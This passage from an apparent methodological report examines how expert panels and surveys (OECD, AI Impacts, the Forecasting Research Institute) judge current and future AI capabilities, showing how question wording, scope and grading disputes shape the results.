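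None of the eleven original experts changed a rating after the discussion. The procedure was a version of the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see the group's results and answer again. This normally brings their opinions closer together. Here the experts learned why they disagreed, but optimists who still thought the narrow reading was more sensible had no reason to change their ratings. Some experts may also have been unwilling to work through 113 questions again.

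### The revised instructions

Before the four mathematics specialists began, the OECD tried to remove the ambiguity about scope. It gave them a summary of the skills the test is meant to measure and nine sample questions of varying difficulty. It also asked each of them to describe one AI system that could attempt the whole numeracy test, and then to rate how that system would do on each question. An expert who follows these instructions can't imagine a different system for each question.

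The new instructions defined the scope well. The four specialists found the task clear and had no trouble judging one system against a varied set of questions. Their ratings still differed widely, with one expert very negative, one mostly positive and two in the middle.

This time the ratings differed because the specialists treated the year of preparation differently. Research on AI for mathematics had sped up since the first round, and language models built for the subject, such as Google's Minerva, had appeared. Three of the four specialists reasoned that AI was already close to solving the test and would be able to after a year of engineering. The fourth, who gave the lowest ratings, judged the techniques available that month, which could not yet solve the test, but he agreed that AI would probably solve it within a year.

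So the four had nearly the same expectations but gave very different ratings. The instructions allowed this because they limited the team to current techniques but gave it a year to work. They didn't specify whether the team could use methods that other researchers published during that year. The OECD concluded that future instructions should set a shorter period. That would reduce the problem, but a cutoff date for new techniques would address it directly.

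As a group, the specialists gave results similar to those of the original eleven, though 12 percentage points lower on Level 2 questions and somewhat higher on the rest. The OECD infers that neither the revised instructions nor the change of expertise substantially affected the group's ratings, but the data are too weak to support much of a conclusion either way. The people and the instructions changed at the same time, so one effect could have hidden the other, and in a group of four the two people in the middle largely determine the majority. A better test would have been to ask the original eleven to rate the questions again under the new instructions.

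The OECD also tried using more experts, in a 2022 study described in *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2*. Twelve members of its existing group, and then a larger number of new experts online, rated AI on 20 science questions from PISA, the OECD's test for 15-year-olds. They were 61% confident that AI would solve the questions. Adding people who answer separately reduces random error, because one person's slip tends to cancel another's, but it does not help when people understand the task differently. If half of a panel of a thousand rates narrow systems and half rates general ones, the average will be very precise but will mix answers to two different questions.

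### The forecast for 2026

In 2021, the OECD also asked the experts what AI would be able to do in 2026. It had asked them to look ten years ahead in the pilot, but shortened this to five because researchers who apply for grants are used to predicting their own results over three to five years. The panel expected AI to be able to answer every literacy and numeracy question on the test by 2026.

The OECD's published tests of actual models used PISA questions rather than the adult test, so the comparison is indirect. According to the OECD's *Artificial intelligence and education and skills*, GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, could answer 73% of the PISA reading questions in November 2022 and did better than the average student. *Text understanding in GPT-4 versus humans* found that GPT-4 did much better than school and university students on difficult passages from admission tests.

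AI progress was slower in mathematics. The OECD's *Putting AI to the test* (2023) reports that GPT-3.5 solved 35% of a set of PISA mathematics tasks and that GPT-4 solved 40% in March 2023, 15 months after the first panel met. Students solved 51% on average. These results fit the pessimists' view of what general systems could do at the time. They do not contradict the majority's view that AI could answer two-thirds of the adult numeracy questions, since the tests differ and the OECD used general models, not systems that a team had spent a year adapting.

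Models have since far surpassed this level, as shown by the 2025 Olympiad result and the top scores on Kelly and colleagues' exam of easy questions. They should be able to handle an expenses log and a bar chart easily. The forecast was almost certainly right about what AI would be able to do, although answering all 113 questions correctly on every attempt would be a stricter requirement.

The dispute about scope has also become less important for this test, because a single general model can now both read charts and do arithmetic. When those tasks needed separate systems, it mattered a great deal whether an expert was rating one question or the whole set.

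### The AI Capability Indicators

In June 2025 the OECD published *Introducing the OECD AI Capability Indicators*, which uses experts differently. The indicators, still in beta, are nine scales of five levels each. Level 1 covers problems AI solved long ago, such as retrieving web pages for a search engine. At Level 5, AI can reproduce every aspect of the corresponding human ability. Thirty specialists in fields such as computer science, psychology and assessment helped develop the scales, and 25 researchers reviewed them. The ratings describe the best systems of November 2024.

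| Domain | Level | Reasons for the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Wide knowledge and many languages, but weak analytical reasoning and invented facts |
| Social interaction | 2 | Language models remember social details but perceive little; social robots perceive more but solve only basic problems |
| Problem solving | 2 | Older, rule-based systems excel in narrow fields; language models are too unreliable |
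| Creativity | 3 | Google's AlphaZero found surprising strategies in games; language models stay closer to their training data |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Systems can monitor their own understanding, but struggle with unfamiliar information |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Systems generalise from stored knowledge but do not keep learning from experience |
| Vision | 3 | Systems cope with modest changes in lighting and appearance, but not with large ones |
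| Manipulation | 2 | Robot arms work well in controlled settings such as factories |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Robots cannot reliably carry out tasks with many steps or work with people |

The OECD now starts from published tests, competitions and studies of particular systems instead of having experts vote on every item. Experts check whether that evidence supports a claim about performance, and give their own estimates where good tests do not exist, as in social interaction and creativity. This should reduce the number of ratings that depend on what an expert happens to imagine. But experts also wrote the descriptions of the levels, which include judgements about how hard different problems are. On the knowledge scale, AI stops inventing facts only at Level 5, while on the critical thinking scale it evaluates its own knowledge critically at Level 3. The OECD attributes the mismatch to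 differing views of how hard the problem is and says it may need to align the scales.

The indicators also set a different standard for having a capability. The 2021 panel judged what was feasible with a year's work, whereas a level on these scales requires reliable performance by existing systems. A few vision systems, for example, showed some Level 4 abilities, but not reliably enough for that rating. The difference between the 2021 literacy result and the 2024 language level therefore should not be read as progress.

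Two chapters give different rules for awarding a level. Under one, a system must reliably have "most aspects" of the ability described at that level, while the other requires it to reproduce "all aspects". Language models reached Level 3 in language under the more lenient rule, despite their weak reasoning and inability to learn from new experience. The stricter rule would have kept them at Level 2.

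Each of the nine ratings is for the best system of any kind, so together they don't describe any single machine. Creativity gets a 3 because of AlphaZero, while language models rate only a 2. In problem solving, the OECD's *From PISA to AI* (2025) puts language models at Level 1, below the rule-based systems behind that domain's rating of 2. Reading the table as a profile of ChatGPT would be the same mistake as assuming that the 2021 optimists were describing one general system.

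The 2021 study was more informative in one respect, because its tables show how many experts agreed on each kind of question and how much the result depended on the rule. The overview of the indicators gives one level and a short explanation for each domain. It acknowledges that many researchers may disagree with the ratings, but it does not report how many of the OECD's own experts would have chosen another level.

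The OECD planned a first update for the beginning of 2026 that would include more advanced reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3. It also planned a monthly survey, modelled on the University of Chicago's panel of economists, in which experts would respond to statements about abilities that public tests don't cover. The project's page, OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, lists publications up to May 2026 but no revised levels. The rating for problem solving, at least, is almost certainly too low for current models.

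The age of the ratings matters because the OECD has begun to base other work on them. In May 2026 it published a measure of how exposed occupations are to AI, which compares the nine capability levels with what each occupation requires. The smaller the gap, the greater the potential exposure. If a level is out of date, the gap will look too wide, and a planner may conclude that people in an occupation have more time to adjust than they do.

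## How question wording changed the answers in two large expert surveys

The OECD changed its instructions and its experts at the same time, so its results don't isolate the effect of wording. Researchers can isolate it by randomly assigning respondents to different wordings and comparing the answers. AI Impacts, a research group, did this in surveys of AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the results of the last two, which had 738 and 2,778 respondents. All of them had recently published in a leading AI conference or journal.

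### How AI Impacts asked about feasibility

In 2023 the researchers asked when AI would be able to do each of 39 tasks, such as folding laundry or building a website that processes payments. They told respondents to count a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could implement it in less than a year, whether or not any laboratory would choose to. This definition is close to the software engineer's sense of "exists" in the council example, and looser than the OECD's, which limited the imaginary team to USD 1 million and current techniques.

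Each respondent considered four tasks, which produced about 250 estimates per task. Half the respondents, chosen at random, estimated how many years it would take for each task to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible (the "fixed-probabilities" framing). The other half estimated how likely each task was to be feasible within a given number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50 (the "fixed-years" framing).

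The two framings should give the same results, because both collect three points on a curve showing how the probability rises over time. An expert who thinks a task has a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years should answer "ten years" under the first framing and "50%" under the second.

To combine the answers, the researchers fitted a smooth curve, known as a gamma distribution, to each person's three points. If Fᵢ(t) is respondent i's probability that the task will be feasible within t years, the curve for a group of n people is

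F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n.

The headline date is the year in which this average curve reaches 50%, which is different from the average of everyone's dates. Suppose one respondent's curve reaches 50% after 10 years and another's after 100. If both curves have the simplest gamma shape, with the same chance of success in every remaining year, the group's curve reaches 50% after about 26 years, while the average of their two dates is 55 years.

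### Asking for a year or a probability

Question wording led to very different forecasts for what AI Impacts calls high-level machine intelligence, meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2023, respondents asked to name a year put a 50% chance of it 17 years away, compared with 34 years for those asked to name a probability. The combined forecast was 24 years, or 2047.

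Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the combined forecast moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047, which is less than the gap between the two framings. The change is still informative because both surveys used both framings. Even the framing that produced the later date in 2023 put it 34 years away, compared with 37 years for the combined forecast in 2022.

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the median answers for each task under both framings. The table shows tasks for which the fixed-probabilities group gave a median of exactly ten years for either a 50% or a 90% chance. If the framing made no difference, the fixed-years group's median probability for ten years would be the same 50% or 90%, apart from random variation.

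| Task | Chance within ten years, when respondents named years | Chance within ten years, when respondents named probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Provide telephone banking as well as human staff | 90% | 40% |
| Answer easily searchable factual questions better than an expert | 90% | 50% |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 90% | 55% |
| Compose a song good enough for the US top forty | 50% | 27.5% |
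| Beat the fastest human runners over 5 km with a two-legged robot | 50% | 30% |
| Write simple, readable Python code | 50% | 50% |
| Produce a song that passes as a particular artist's new work | 50% | 60% |
| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place | 50% | 65% |

A planner might call a capability "near-future" if experts give it at least an even chance within ten years. The top-forty song would then qualify under one framing and fall far short under the other.

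The size of the effect varies, so subtracting a fixed amount can't correct for it. The effect disappears for Python code and reverses for the last two tasks, even though imitating an artist's song seems similar to composing a hit. Individual rows are noisy because each researcher answered questions about only four tasks. But AI Impacts found that the fixed-years framing gave later dates for most tasks and occupations. It also gave later dates for high-level machine intelligence, where a typing error allowed an exact comparison. AI Impacts asked one group for the probability within 40 years instead of the intended 50, and the median answer was 30%. The other group estimated when the probability would reach 50%, and the median answer was 40 years.

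In a preprint of the later paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) say they do not know which framing is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight. That is a reasonable compromise, but the right answer may not be halfway between them. The years in the question may cause the effect by acting as a hint. Someone who sees 10, 20 and 50 years may assume these cover the sensible range and a high probability belongs near the end of it. To test this, the researchers would have to give different groups different sets of years.

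### All tasks and all occupations

A second comparison produced an even larger difference. In 2023, 1,714 respondents answered the question about machines that can do every task, and 774 answered a question about the "full automation of labour", when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions included an instruction to consider feasibility, not adoption.

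| Survey | 50% chance for all tasks | 50% chance for all occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

These dates seem to be in the wrong order. If an occupation is made up of tasks, machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. In a starker example from the 2016 medians, respondents who named years put a 50% chance of automating every task 40 years away, but a 50% chance of automating the job of AI researcher 50 years away.

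The gap is a framing effect if the two questions describe the same event. But Grace and colleagues point out that the questions differed in other ways, some of which changed what the researchers were asking.

The tasks question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, and the occupations question did not. Someone who expects a devastating war could therefore give a later date for occupations without contradicting themselves. A rough calculation suggests this can't explain the whole gap. In 2016, the median respondent gave a 90% chance of automating all tasks within 100 years, but only a 50% chance of automating all occupations within 90. If disruption were the only reason for the difference, respondents would have had to believe there was about a 45% chance that a disaster would prevent automation for the rest of the century and beyond.

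The order of the questions may also have mattered. Before the question about all occupations, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job they expected to be among the last that machines could take over. Thinking about hard cases could have pushed their final answer later. In 2023, the largest group of suggested jobs, with 91 suggestions, was in computing and mathematics, so many respondents were thinking of work like their own. However, their answers were not strictly consistent. In 2016, the median date for the job they had named was 100 years away, but the median for all occupations was 90, even though all occupations would include that job.

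Respondents may also have interpreted the questions differently. "Surgeon" suggests physical work, while "every task" may suggest desk work, so respondents may have considered physical work in only one of the questions. Some may have thought about when employers would replace people, despite the instruction to consider only feasibility. Grace and colleagues also accept that the relationship between tasks and occupations is debatable. A council clerk, for example, has to notice which tasks need doing and take responsibility for the results, and an expert might not count either as a task.

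The surveys changed all these things at once, so they can't show how much each contributed. A clearer test would add the condition about disruption to both questions and ask some people about all tasks only after they had considered the same four occupations.

A third estimate was much closer to the tasks date. The researchers asked people how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. If someone reported a third of the distance in ten years, the same pace would cover the rest in another 20. The median projection in 2023 was 19 years, compared with 24 years for all tasks and 93 for all occupations. The occupations date therefore seems like the outlier, but the projection covers only each respondent's own area and assumes a constant pace of progress.

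### Three scenarios, none below "slow"

The Forecasting Research Institute began a monthly survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in June 2025. The panel includes more than 300 experts, 60 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and about 1,400 members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first results.

One question described three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. The scenarios covered what AI could do, whether or not people were using it. A capability counted only if it was roughly as reliable as a human professional and cost no more than that professional's time.

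| | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance software work | AI can do about half the jobs that take an experienced person eight hours | AI can do almost all jobs of up to five days | No human freelancer can outperform AI |
| Creative work | Songs as good as a major label's, but novels need heavy rewriting | Novels that publishers could release after normal editing | Novels good enough for a Pulitzer Prize |
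| Household robots | Make coffee and load dishwashers in some modern homes, more slowly than most people | Do the same in any American home, as fast as most people | Work in any home in the world and fix the plumbing too |

The question had no option below "slow". One critic considered the slow scenario human-level AI or close to it, and thought it very unlikely by 2030. Others thought most of it was close to what AI could do in 2025. One of the report's authors said some people believed it had already happened. One panellist wrote that even the moderate scenario looked achievable with existing technology, though they were less sure about the robots.

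These respondents disagreed about what AI can already do as well as what it will do in the future. Someone who chose the slow scenario would be expecting almost no progress in five years if they thought it had already arrived, but could be expecting a lot of progress if they thought it was close to human-level AI. Some may also have pictured a system that only sometimes succeeds, although the instructions specified one as consistent as a professional.

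The question's defenders pointed out that respondents were asked which scenario would *best match* the world in 2030, so the slow scenario would still be the closest match if AI fell short of it. The instructions also acknowledged that people might disagree with the descriptions or expect some abilities to advance faster than others. Other questions in the survey let respondents predict little change. For example, experts gave a 15% chance that AI's impact by 2040 would be no greater than that of a "technology of the year" such as the video recorder.

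The "best match" wording gives sceptics a valid answer, but it groups them with people who expect exactly what the slow scenario describes. It also doesn't rule out a framing effect, since calling an ambitious scenario "slow" may make it seem like the least one could reasonably expect.

One defender argued that the results showed little sign of such an effect, because the experts did not treat the slow scenario as wildly ambitious. The critic replied, correctly, that nobody can tell from a single version how people would have answered another. The AI Impacts researchers, for example, discovered the gap between tasks and occupations only because they asked both questions. The institute has said that it is testing different framings in the panel's later surveys.

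### When a share of votes became a probability

The scenario question also caused a misunderstanding of its percentages. It asked what share of the panel would choose each scenario when looking back from the end of 2030. The average expert expected 28% of panellists to choose slow progress and 23% to choose rapid progress. The institute first reported the 23% as the chance of rapid progress, and Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* repeated it as the experts' odds.

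A share of votes and a probability are different things. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that she will win the election. In the case of the panel, suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a probability p. If it happens, she expects a share a of the panel to recognise it, and if it doesn't, she expects a share b to choose "rapid" anyway. The average share she should expect is

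s = p × a + (1 − p) × b.

If a respondent is certain that the panel will be unanimous and correct, then a is 100%, b is 0%, and an answer of 23% means that she gives rapid progress a 23% chance. But if she expects 80% of the panel to recognise rapid progress when it has happened (a) and 15% to see it when it hasn't (b), the same answer means that she gives it a chance of only about 12%. Other values of a and b could put her probability above 23%. The survey did not ask for a or b, so nobody can calculate the respondents' probabilities from the published average.

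Experts may also misjudge how their colleagues will answer. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 44% of those asked said they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about when high-level machine intelligence would arrive, although the forecasts varied widely. AI Impacts had noticed the same lack of awareness in 2016.

The institute had good reason to ask about votes, because no official record will show in 2030 whether progress was "rapid", whereas the panel's vote can be used to score the forecasts. But respondents had to make a complicated prediction at the end of a question more than three pages long. One forecaster on the panel, who also worked for the institute, later said that he had misunderstood it. Others may have given their own odds of rapid progress, or the odds that "rapid" would win the most votes. After critics raised the problem in November 2025, the institute corrected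 the report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The corrected description is accurate, but readers still can't tell what each respondent meant.

In a later survey on AI and the economy, the institute's researchers asked for the probability that each scenario would receive the most votes. The median expert gave rapid progress 10%. But when the institute gave its regular panel a shorter version of that survey in February 2026, the median was 20%. Two groups of experts can differ by a factor of two on much the same question, so comparing either result with the original 23% doesn't show how much the new wording changed the answers. The later survey also showed respondents the average answers to the original question, which may have influenced them.

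The panel's newer question about artificial general intelligence separates the probability from the date. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts first gave the probability that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The median was 80%, which includes doubt about whether the panel would recognise such a system. They then gave the year in which they expected this to happen, if it did, and the median was 2050. The definition requires AI to outperform a highly skilled professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

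### Implications for questions about the present

All these questions were about the future, so applying the results to what AI can do now is mostly inference. Experts in such surveys have also misjudged the present, giving future dates for some milestones that had already been met. But a question about today's systems removes some sources of doubt, such as how fast research will move.

A question about the present can vary the success rate instead of a future date. An organiser could ask how confident experts are that a system names every speaker correctly in at least 95% of council meetings, or ask for the highest success rate that they are at least 90% sure the system reaches. A consistent expert would answer both questions from the same beliefs. The AI Impacts results suggest that real experts might not, but its surveys did not test these two wordings, so they don't show which would give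 the more favourable answer.

The gap between tasks and occupations suggests that experts may say AI can take meeting minutes but deny that it can do a minute-taker's job. Most of the proposed explanations, including the confusion between feasibility and adoption, would also apply to questions about present systems. The condition about future disruption would not apply, because a disaster in 2040 can't change what a system does today. If that condition caused part of the gap, the gap should be smaller for questions about the present.

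The scenario dispute needs less extrapolation because the people involved already disagreed about the AI of 2025. A list of capability levels should include an option below the lowest level. Otherwise, an expert who thinks no system has reached that level has to give the same answer as one who thinks a system has just reached it.

A vote share and a probability are different quantities, whatever the date. A panellist who predicts that 60% of her colleagues will call a capability "existing" may herself be certain that it exists, certain that it doesn't, or unsure.

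Even when a survey asks experts directly for their own views, combining their answers creates an ambiguity. If a panel's average probability that a capability exists today is 50%, everyone may be unsure, or half may be certain that it does and half certain that it doesn't. Murphy and colleagues found that about half the variation in their panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

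## Milestones that researchers dated to the future after they had been met

In 2022, AI Impacts reused the 32 tasks from its 2016 survey so that it could compare the answers. AI had already done some of the tasks by then, which created an unplanned test of whether AI researchers know what AI can do. Anyone who knew a task had been done should have put it zero years away.

In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), Scott Alexander compared the two sets of answers with his own record of when AI met each milestone. For each survey, he used the median date at which respondents gave the milestone a 50% chance of having been met. He judged that AI had met three of the milestones well before the 2022 survey.

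| Milestone | Met, according to Alexander | Median date given in 2016 | Median date given in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2019 | 2027 |
| Group images of objects not seen in training | 2021 | Mid-2020 | 2025 |
| Write simple Python code, such as a sorting program | 2021 | 2026 | 2025 |

In 2019 a program called Pluribus beat professionals, including a former World Series champion, at Texas hold 'em. The 2016 respondents had correctly predicted that this would take three years. But in 2022, three years after Pluribus won, respondents put the same milestone five years away. Few people can have contradicted themselves, because only about 6% of the 2022 respondents had also answered in 2016.

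A median of five years means that at least half the people asked said five years or more. The others could have given any shorter time, and Alexander notes that a few answered zero. Each median probably comes from a few dozen people's answers, since each of the 738 respondents saw only some of the questions and half gave probabilities instead of years.

### The comparison with ChatGPT

Alexander considered whether it was an unfair trick to ask about milestones that had already been met, since respondents might have assumed that a survey about the future would not ask about the past and concluded that they had misunderstood the question. He therefore looked at five milestones that nobody had publicly met when the survey closed but ChatGPT met soon afterwards. Respondents had put them four, five, five, nine and ten years away.

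Those figures match the five milestones that his table dates to 2022. Three involve answering questions: simple factual ones, open-ended ones that a web search could settle, and ones with no agreed answer. The other two are explaining a program's moves in a computer game and learning to sort long lists of numbers.

Alexander puts ChatGPT's release three months after the survey, but the gap was nearly four. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) gives the closing date as 3 August, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. This hardly matters, because the survey counted a task as feasible if a leading laboratory could do it in less than a year. If ChatGPT met these milestones in November, they were already feasible in August, and the right answer for them was also zero.

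No outsider could have recognised the five milestones as old achievements, so confusion at seeing old achievements can't explain the answers. But the five questions had the same wording as the others. That wording may have discouraged people from answering "zero" for both groups of milestones, so the comparison can't rule out that explanation.

### Why respondents said "five years"

Respondents may not have known that the milestones had been met. Someone who works on medical images has little reason to follow poker programs, and the survey assigned tasks at random, not by specialism. The 2023 survey provides a rough test of this explanation, because by then ChatGPT had been in the news for almost a year and poker programs had not. Grace and colleagues compared answers across the two surveys among people who named years, using averages that leave out extreme answers. The forecast date for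 answering questions with no agreed answer moved about five years closer, and the date for open-ended factual questions moved 2.3 years closer. The date for poker moved only one year closer and the date for grouping images 0.2 years, and neither of these two changes was statistically significant.

That pattern fits the explanation that respondents didn't know what AI could already do, since their answers moved most where there had been publicity. But the date for a two-legged robot winning a 5 km race also moved 3.5 years closer, so respondents had become more optimistic about some things unrelated to ChatGPT. Almost every AI researcher knew about ChatGPT by October 2023, so ignorance also doesn't explain why taking five years off the ten in Alexander's table still leaves the milestone about five years away.

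Those respondents may have known what AI could do but read the milestone more strictly than Alexander did. The questionnaire for AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) allows a stricter reading. In the Python task, the system is "given only" a definition of a sorted list and some examples of lists being sorted by a standard method called quicksort. Language models that write code were trained on many quicksort programs, so they met the milestone if "given" covers only the instructions at the time of use, but not if it also covers training.

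The poker milestone is ambiguous too. The World Series of Poker includes several kinds of poker, and Pluribus played one of them, at tables of six. A respondent who pictured a machine winning a full tournament, or competing well in every event, could reasonably have said that this was still to come.

There is a little direct evidence of strict reading. In an online discussion in 2025, someone who said they had taken one of the surveys argued that ChatGPT's code still did not clearly meet the Python milestone, because it neglected unusual inputs. One anonymous comment can't show how most respondents were thinking. But 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by a careers charity, is also more cautious than Alexander, and says that AI may have met the Python milestone in 2023 and certainly had by 2024. On that view, the 2022 respondents were too pessimistic about the next year or two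 but right about the present. (The review gives their forecast as about 2027, not 2025, probably because it used the combined forecast, which includes the people who were asked for probabilities.)

The survey may have implied that none of the tasks was feasible yet. It asked how many years "until" each task "will be feasible" and had no option for tasks that were already feasible. Some questions also came with notes on the state of the art that AI Impacts had carried over from 2016, and a respondent who trusted them would have thought AI was less advanced than it was. The note on one Atari task described a 2015 system that beat professional game testers at 47% of the games, and a note on recognising objects began with "Currently" but cited papers from 2015 and 2016.

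The gamma curves behind AI Impacts' combined forecasts have the same gap. Each respondent's curve gives a probability of zero at zero years, so the average curve does too, no matter how many respondents think the task is already feasible. Alexander's medians don't have this problem, because they come directly from the answers.

Alexander favours a fourth explanation, that people with no real forecast give a number of years that sounds reasonable. "Five years" suggests that a problem is hard but not hopeless, whether the answer is given in 2016 or 2022. He tested the idea by measuring how far each predicted date had moved in the six years between the surveys. The movement would be zero if respondents had kept to the same date, and six years if they had kept to the same number of years away. The median was three years, halfway between the two.

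The answers also cluster on round numbers. In Alexander's table for 2022, 16 of the 32 medians are exactly five years away and another six are exactly ten. People who are unsure also round their answers, so the clustering alone doesn't prove that respondents had no forecast. The usual distance was longer in 2016, when 15 of the medians were ten years and only four were five. Eight milestones went from ten years away to five, and Python went from ten to three, which suggests that respondents had noticed some progress.

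These explanations can combine. A researcher who has never heard of Pluribus has no reason to answer "zero" and may answer "five" out of a habit of giving a stock number of years. This combination seems the most likely explanation for poker, because the median moved further away after the milestone was met. A strict reading of the question is more plausible for Python, where the wording supports it and respondents had clearly noticed progress. The lack of an "already" option probably added to the problem in both cases.

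Small changes to the survey would help to separate the explanations.

| Explanation | Change to the survey | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents did not know | Give a random half of them two sentences about the best existing result | Those who read the sentences say "already feasible" much more often |
| They read the milestone strictly | Ask those who still say "not yet" what the existing system lacks | They name a specific condition, such as other kinds of poker |
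| The survey implied "not yet" | Offer a random half an "already feasible" option | The option alone greatly increases the number of such answers |
| They gave a stock distance | Mix finished tasks with unfinished ones that sound equally hard | Both kinds get about the same number of years |

AI Impacts has published the anonymised responses, which could answer part of this. Respondents who gave probabilities instead of years could comfortably enter 100% for a task they thought AI could already do. If they also gave the poker milestone a middling chance of being met within ten years, the awkwardness of answering "zero years" can't be the main cause.

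### Graders who disagree about what AI had done

All this assumes that Alexander was right about which milestones AI had met. Patrick Levermore (2023), a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, graded the same 32 in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*. He judged that AI had met ten of them by February 2023, and was 90% confident that the true number was between seven and 15. That range is wide for a question about the past, especially since he had looked into every milestone.

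Alexander's essay marks 11 milestones as met in its table of the 2016 forecasts and nine in its table of the 2022 forecasts. The three lists differ on only three items.

| Milestone | Levermore | Alexander's table for 2016 | Alexander's table for 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a high-school history essay that earns high grades | Not met | Met in 2023 | Met in 2023 |
| Transcribe varied accents in a noisy place as well as a typical person | Met | Met in 2022 | Not met |
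| Turn a short video into a realistic view from a very different angle | Met | Met in 2021 | Not met |
| Total met, out of 32 | 10 | 11 | 9 |

The dispute about the essay is partly about evidence and partly about timing. Levermore looked for a teacher who had given high marks to an essay written wholly by ChatGPT, but found none. One teacher had marked two such history essays at 9 out of 20 or lower. A commenter on his post had ChatGPT write about the survey's own example, whaling and the industrial revolution. The commenter's friend, a history teacher, gave the essay 5 out of 9, which is a strong pass for a British pupil aged 14 to 16 but not a high grade. Levermore thought GPT-4 probably did meet the standard, but OpenAI released it in March 2023, just after his cut-off and before Alexander wrote in June.

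Levermore could still have counted GPT-4, because a model released in March was already feasible in February under the survey's definition. He counted only what laboratories had publicly shown, which is easier to check but stricter than the question respondents answered. He says his total is probably too low for this reason.

Whether the transcription milestone had been met depends more on its wording than on the date. OpenAI's Whisper, released in 2022, came close to professional transcribers on English speech, and a typical person is worse at transcription than a professional. But the milestone also requires handling a noisy place and a variety of accents, and a system that matches people on clear recordings can still fail under those conditions. Alexander does not explain in the essay why the verdict changed between tables.

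It gives none for the video item either, which may be a slip. The item would be hard to grade anyway, because nobody has said how different a "substantially different angle" must be. The survey's example is a walk through a house along a very different path from the one in the original video, which is much harder than moving the camera a few steps. Levermore's table shortens the milestone to "Generate video from a photograph", which is a different task. His fuller notes may well have used the right wording, but someone reading the table would misunderstand what AI had done.

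The three lists agree that eight of the other 29 milestones were met and 21 were not. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because Alexander commented on a draft of Levermore's post, so the two did not grade independently. Levermore also reversed two of his verdicts within days of publishing, deciding that AI had not yet beaten the best players at the video game StarCraft but could explain its moves in games. The changes cancelled out, so his total stayed at ten. Two graders can also reach similar totals while disagreeing about which milestones AI has met.

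Levermore's verdicts also allow a check on how much the 2016 experts knew. He used the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

B = (1/N) × Σ (pⱼ − oⱼ)²,

where N is the number of milestones, pⱼ is the probability given to milestone j, and oⱼ is 1 if AI met it and 0 if not. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The experts scored 0.21, and would have done worse if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long, or to come 1.5 times as fast. Levermore concludes that they forecast fairly well.

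Levermore estimated that the experts expected about nine of the 32 milestones to have happened. A forecaster who gave every milestone the same 28% chance (9/32) would have scored 0.22, almost as good as the experts. So the experts were about right on the overall pace but showed little skill in predicting which milestones would come first. Levermore's method may understate their skill, because he rounded most of their probabilities down. But Alexander's finding for 2022 also suggests little skill, since the correlation between those respondents' expected order of milestones and the actual order was only 0.1 to 0.2.

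### Atari games that nobody had tried

Graders have the most trouble with tasks that look feasible but nobody has attempted in full. In 2020 Google DeepMind announced that its Agent57 system had beaten a human standard at all 57 games in a widely used test. Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, then tried to decide whether AI had met one of her own milestones, which was to outperform professional game testers at all Atari games without game-specific knowledge.

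She had to decide what "professional" and "all" meant. For at least 49 of the games, the human scores seemed to come from professional testers, but the source of the rest was less clear. "All" was a bigger problem, because the Atari 2600 console alone has hundreds of games and Agent57 had played 57. Respondents may have taken "all Atari games" to mean the games in the standard test, but the wording did not limit it to those games.

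Grace argued that success on the 57 games made success on the others likely. The test's creators started with 381 games listed on Wikipedia, kept the 123 that met practical conditions such as having a single-player mode, and drew 50 of those at random. If Agent57 had been unable to play five of the 123, a random draw of 50 would have missed all five only about 7% of the time. A perfect record on the sample is therefore good evidence that the system could play nearly all the eligible games. It is weaker evidence that the system could play all of them, or the 258 games that were never eligible.

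The games had been drawn at random, but researchers had then spent about eight years improving their systems on them, and a different set might have needed different methods. Grace thought the extra work was unlikely to take a leading laboratory more than a year, and concluded that the task was more likely than not already feasible.

Levermore and Alexander both list this milestone as unmet in 2023, and the 2022 respondents dated it to 2027. If Grace was right, this is another milestone that respondents dated to the future after it had been met, and all three totals are at least one too low. The graders were right if the question requires someone to have actually beaten the testers at every game. Knowing more about Agent57 would not settle the disagreement, which is about how much one may infer about the untried part of a task from the part someone has tried.

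### The mathematics milestones

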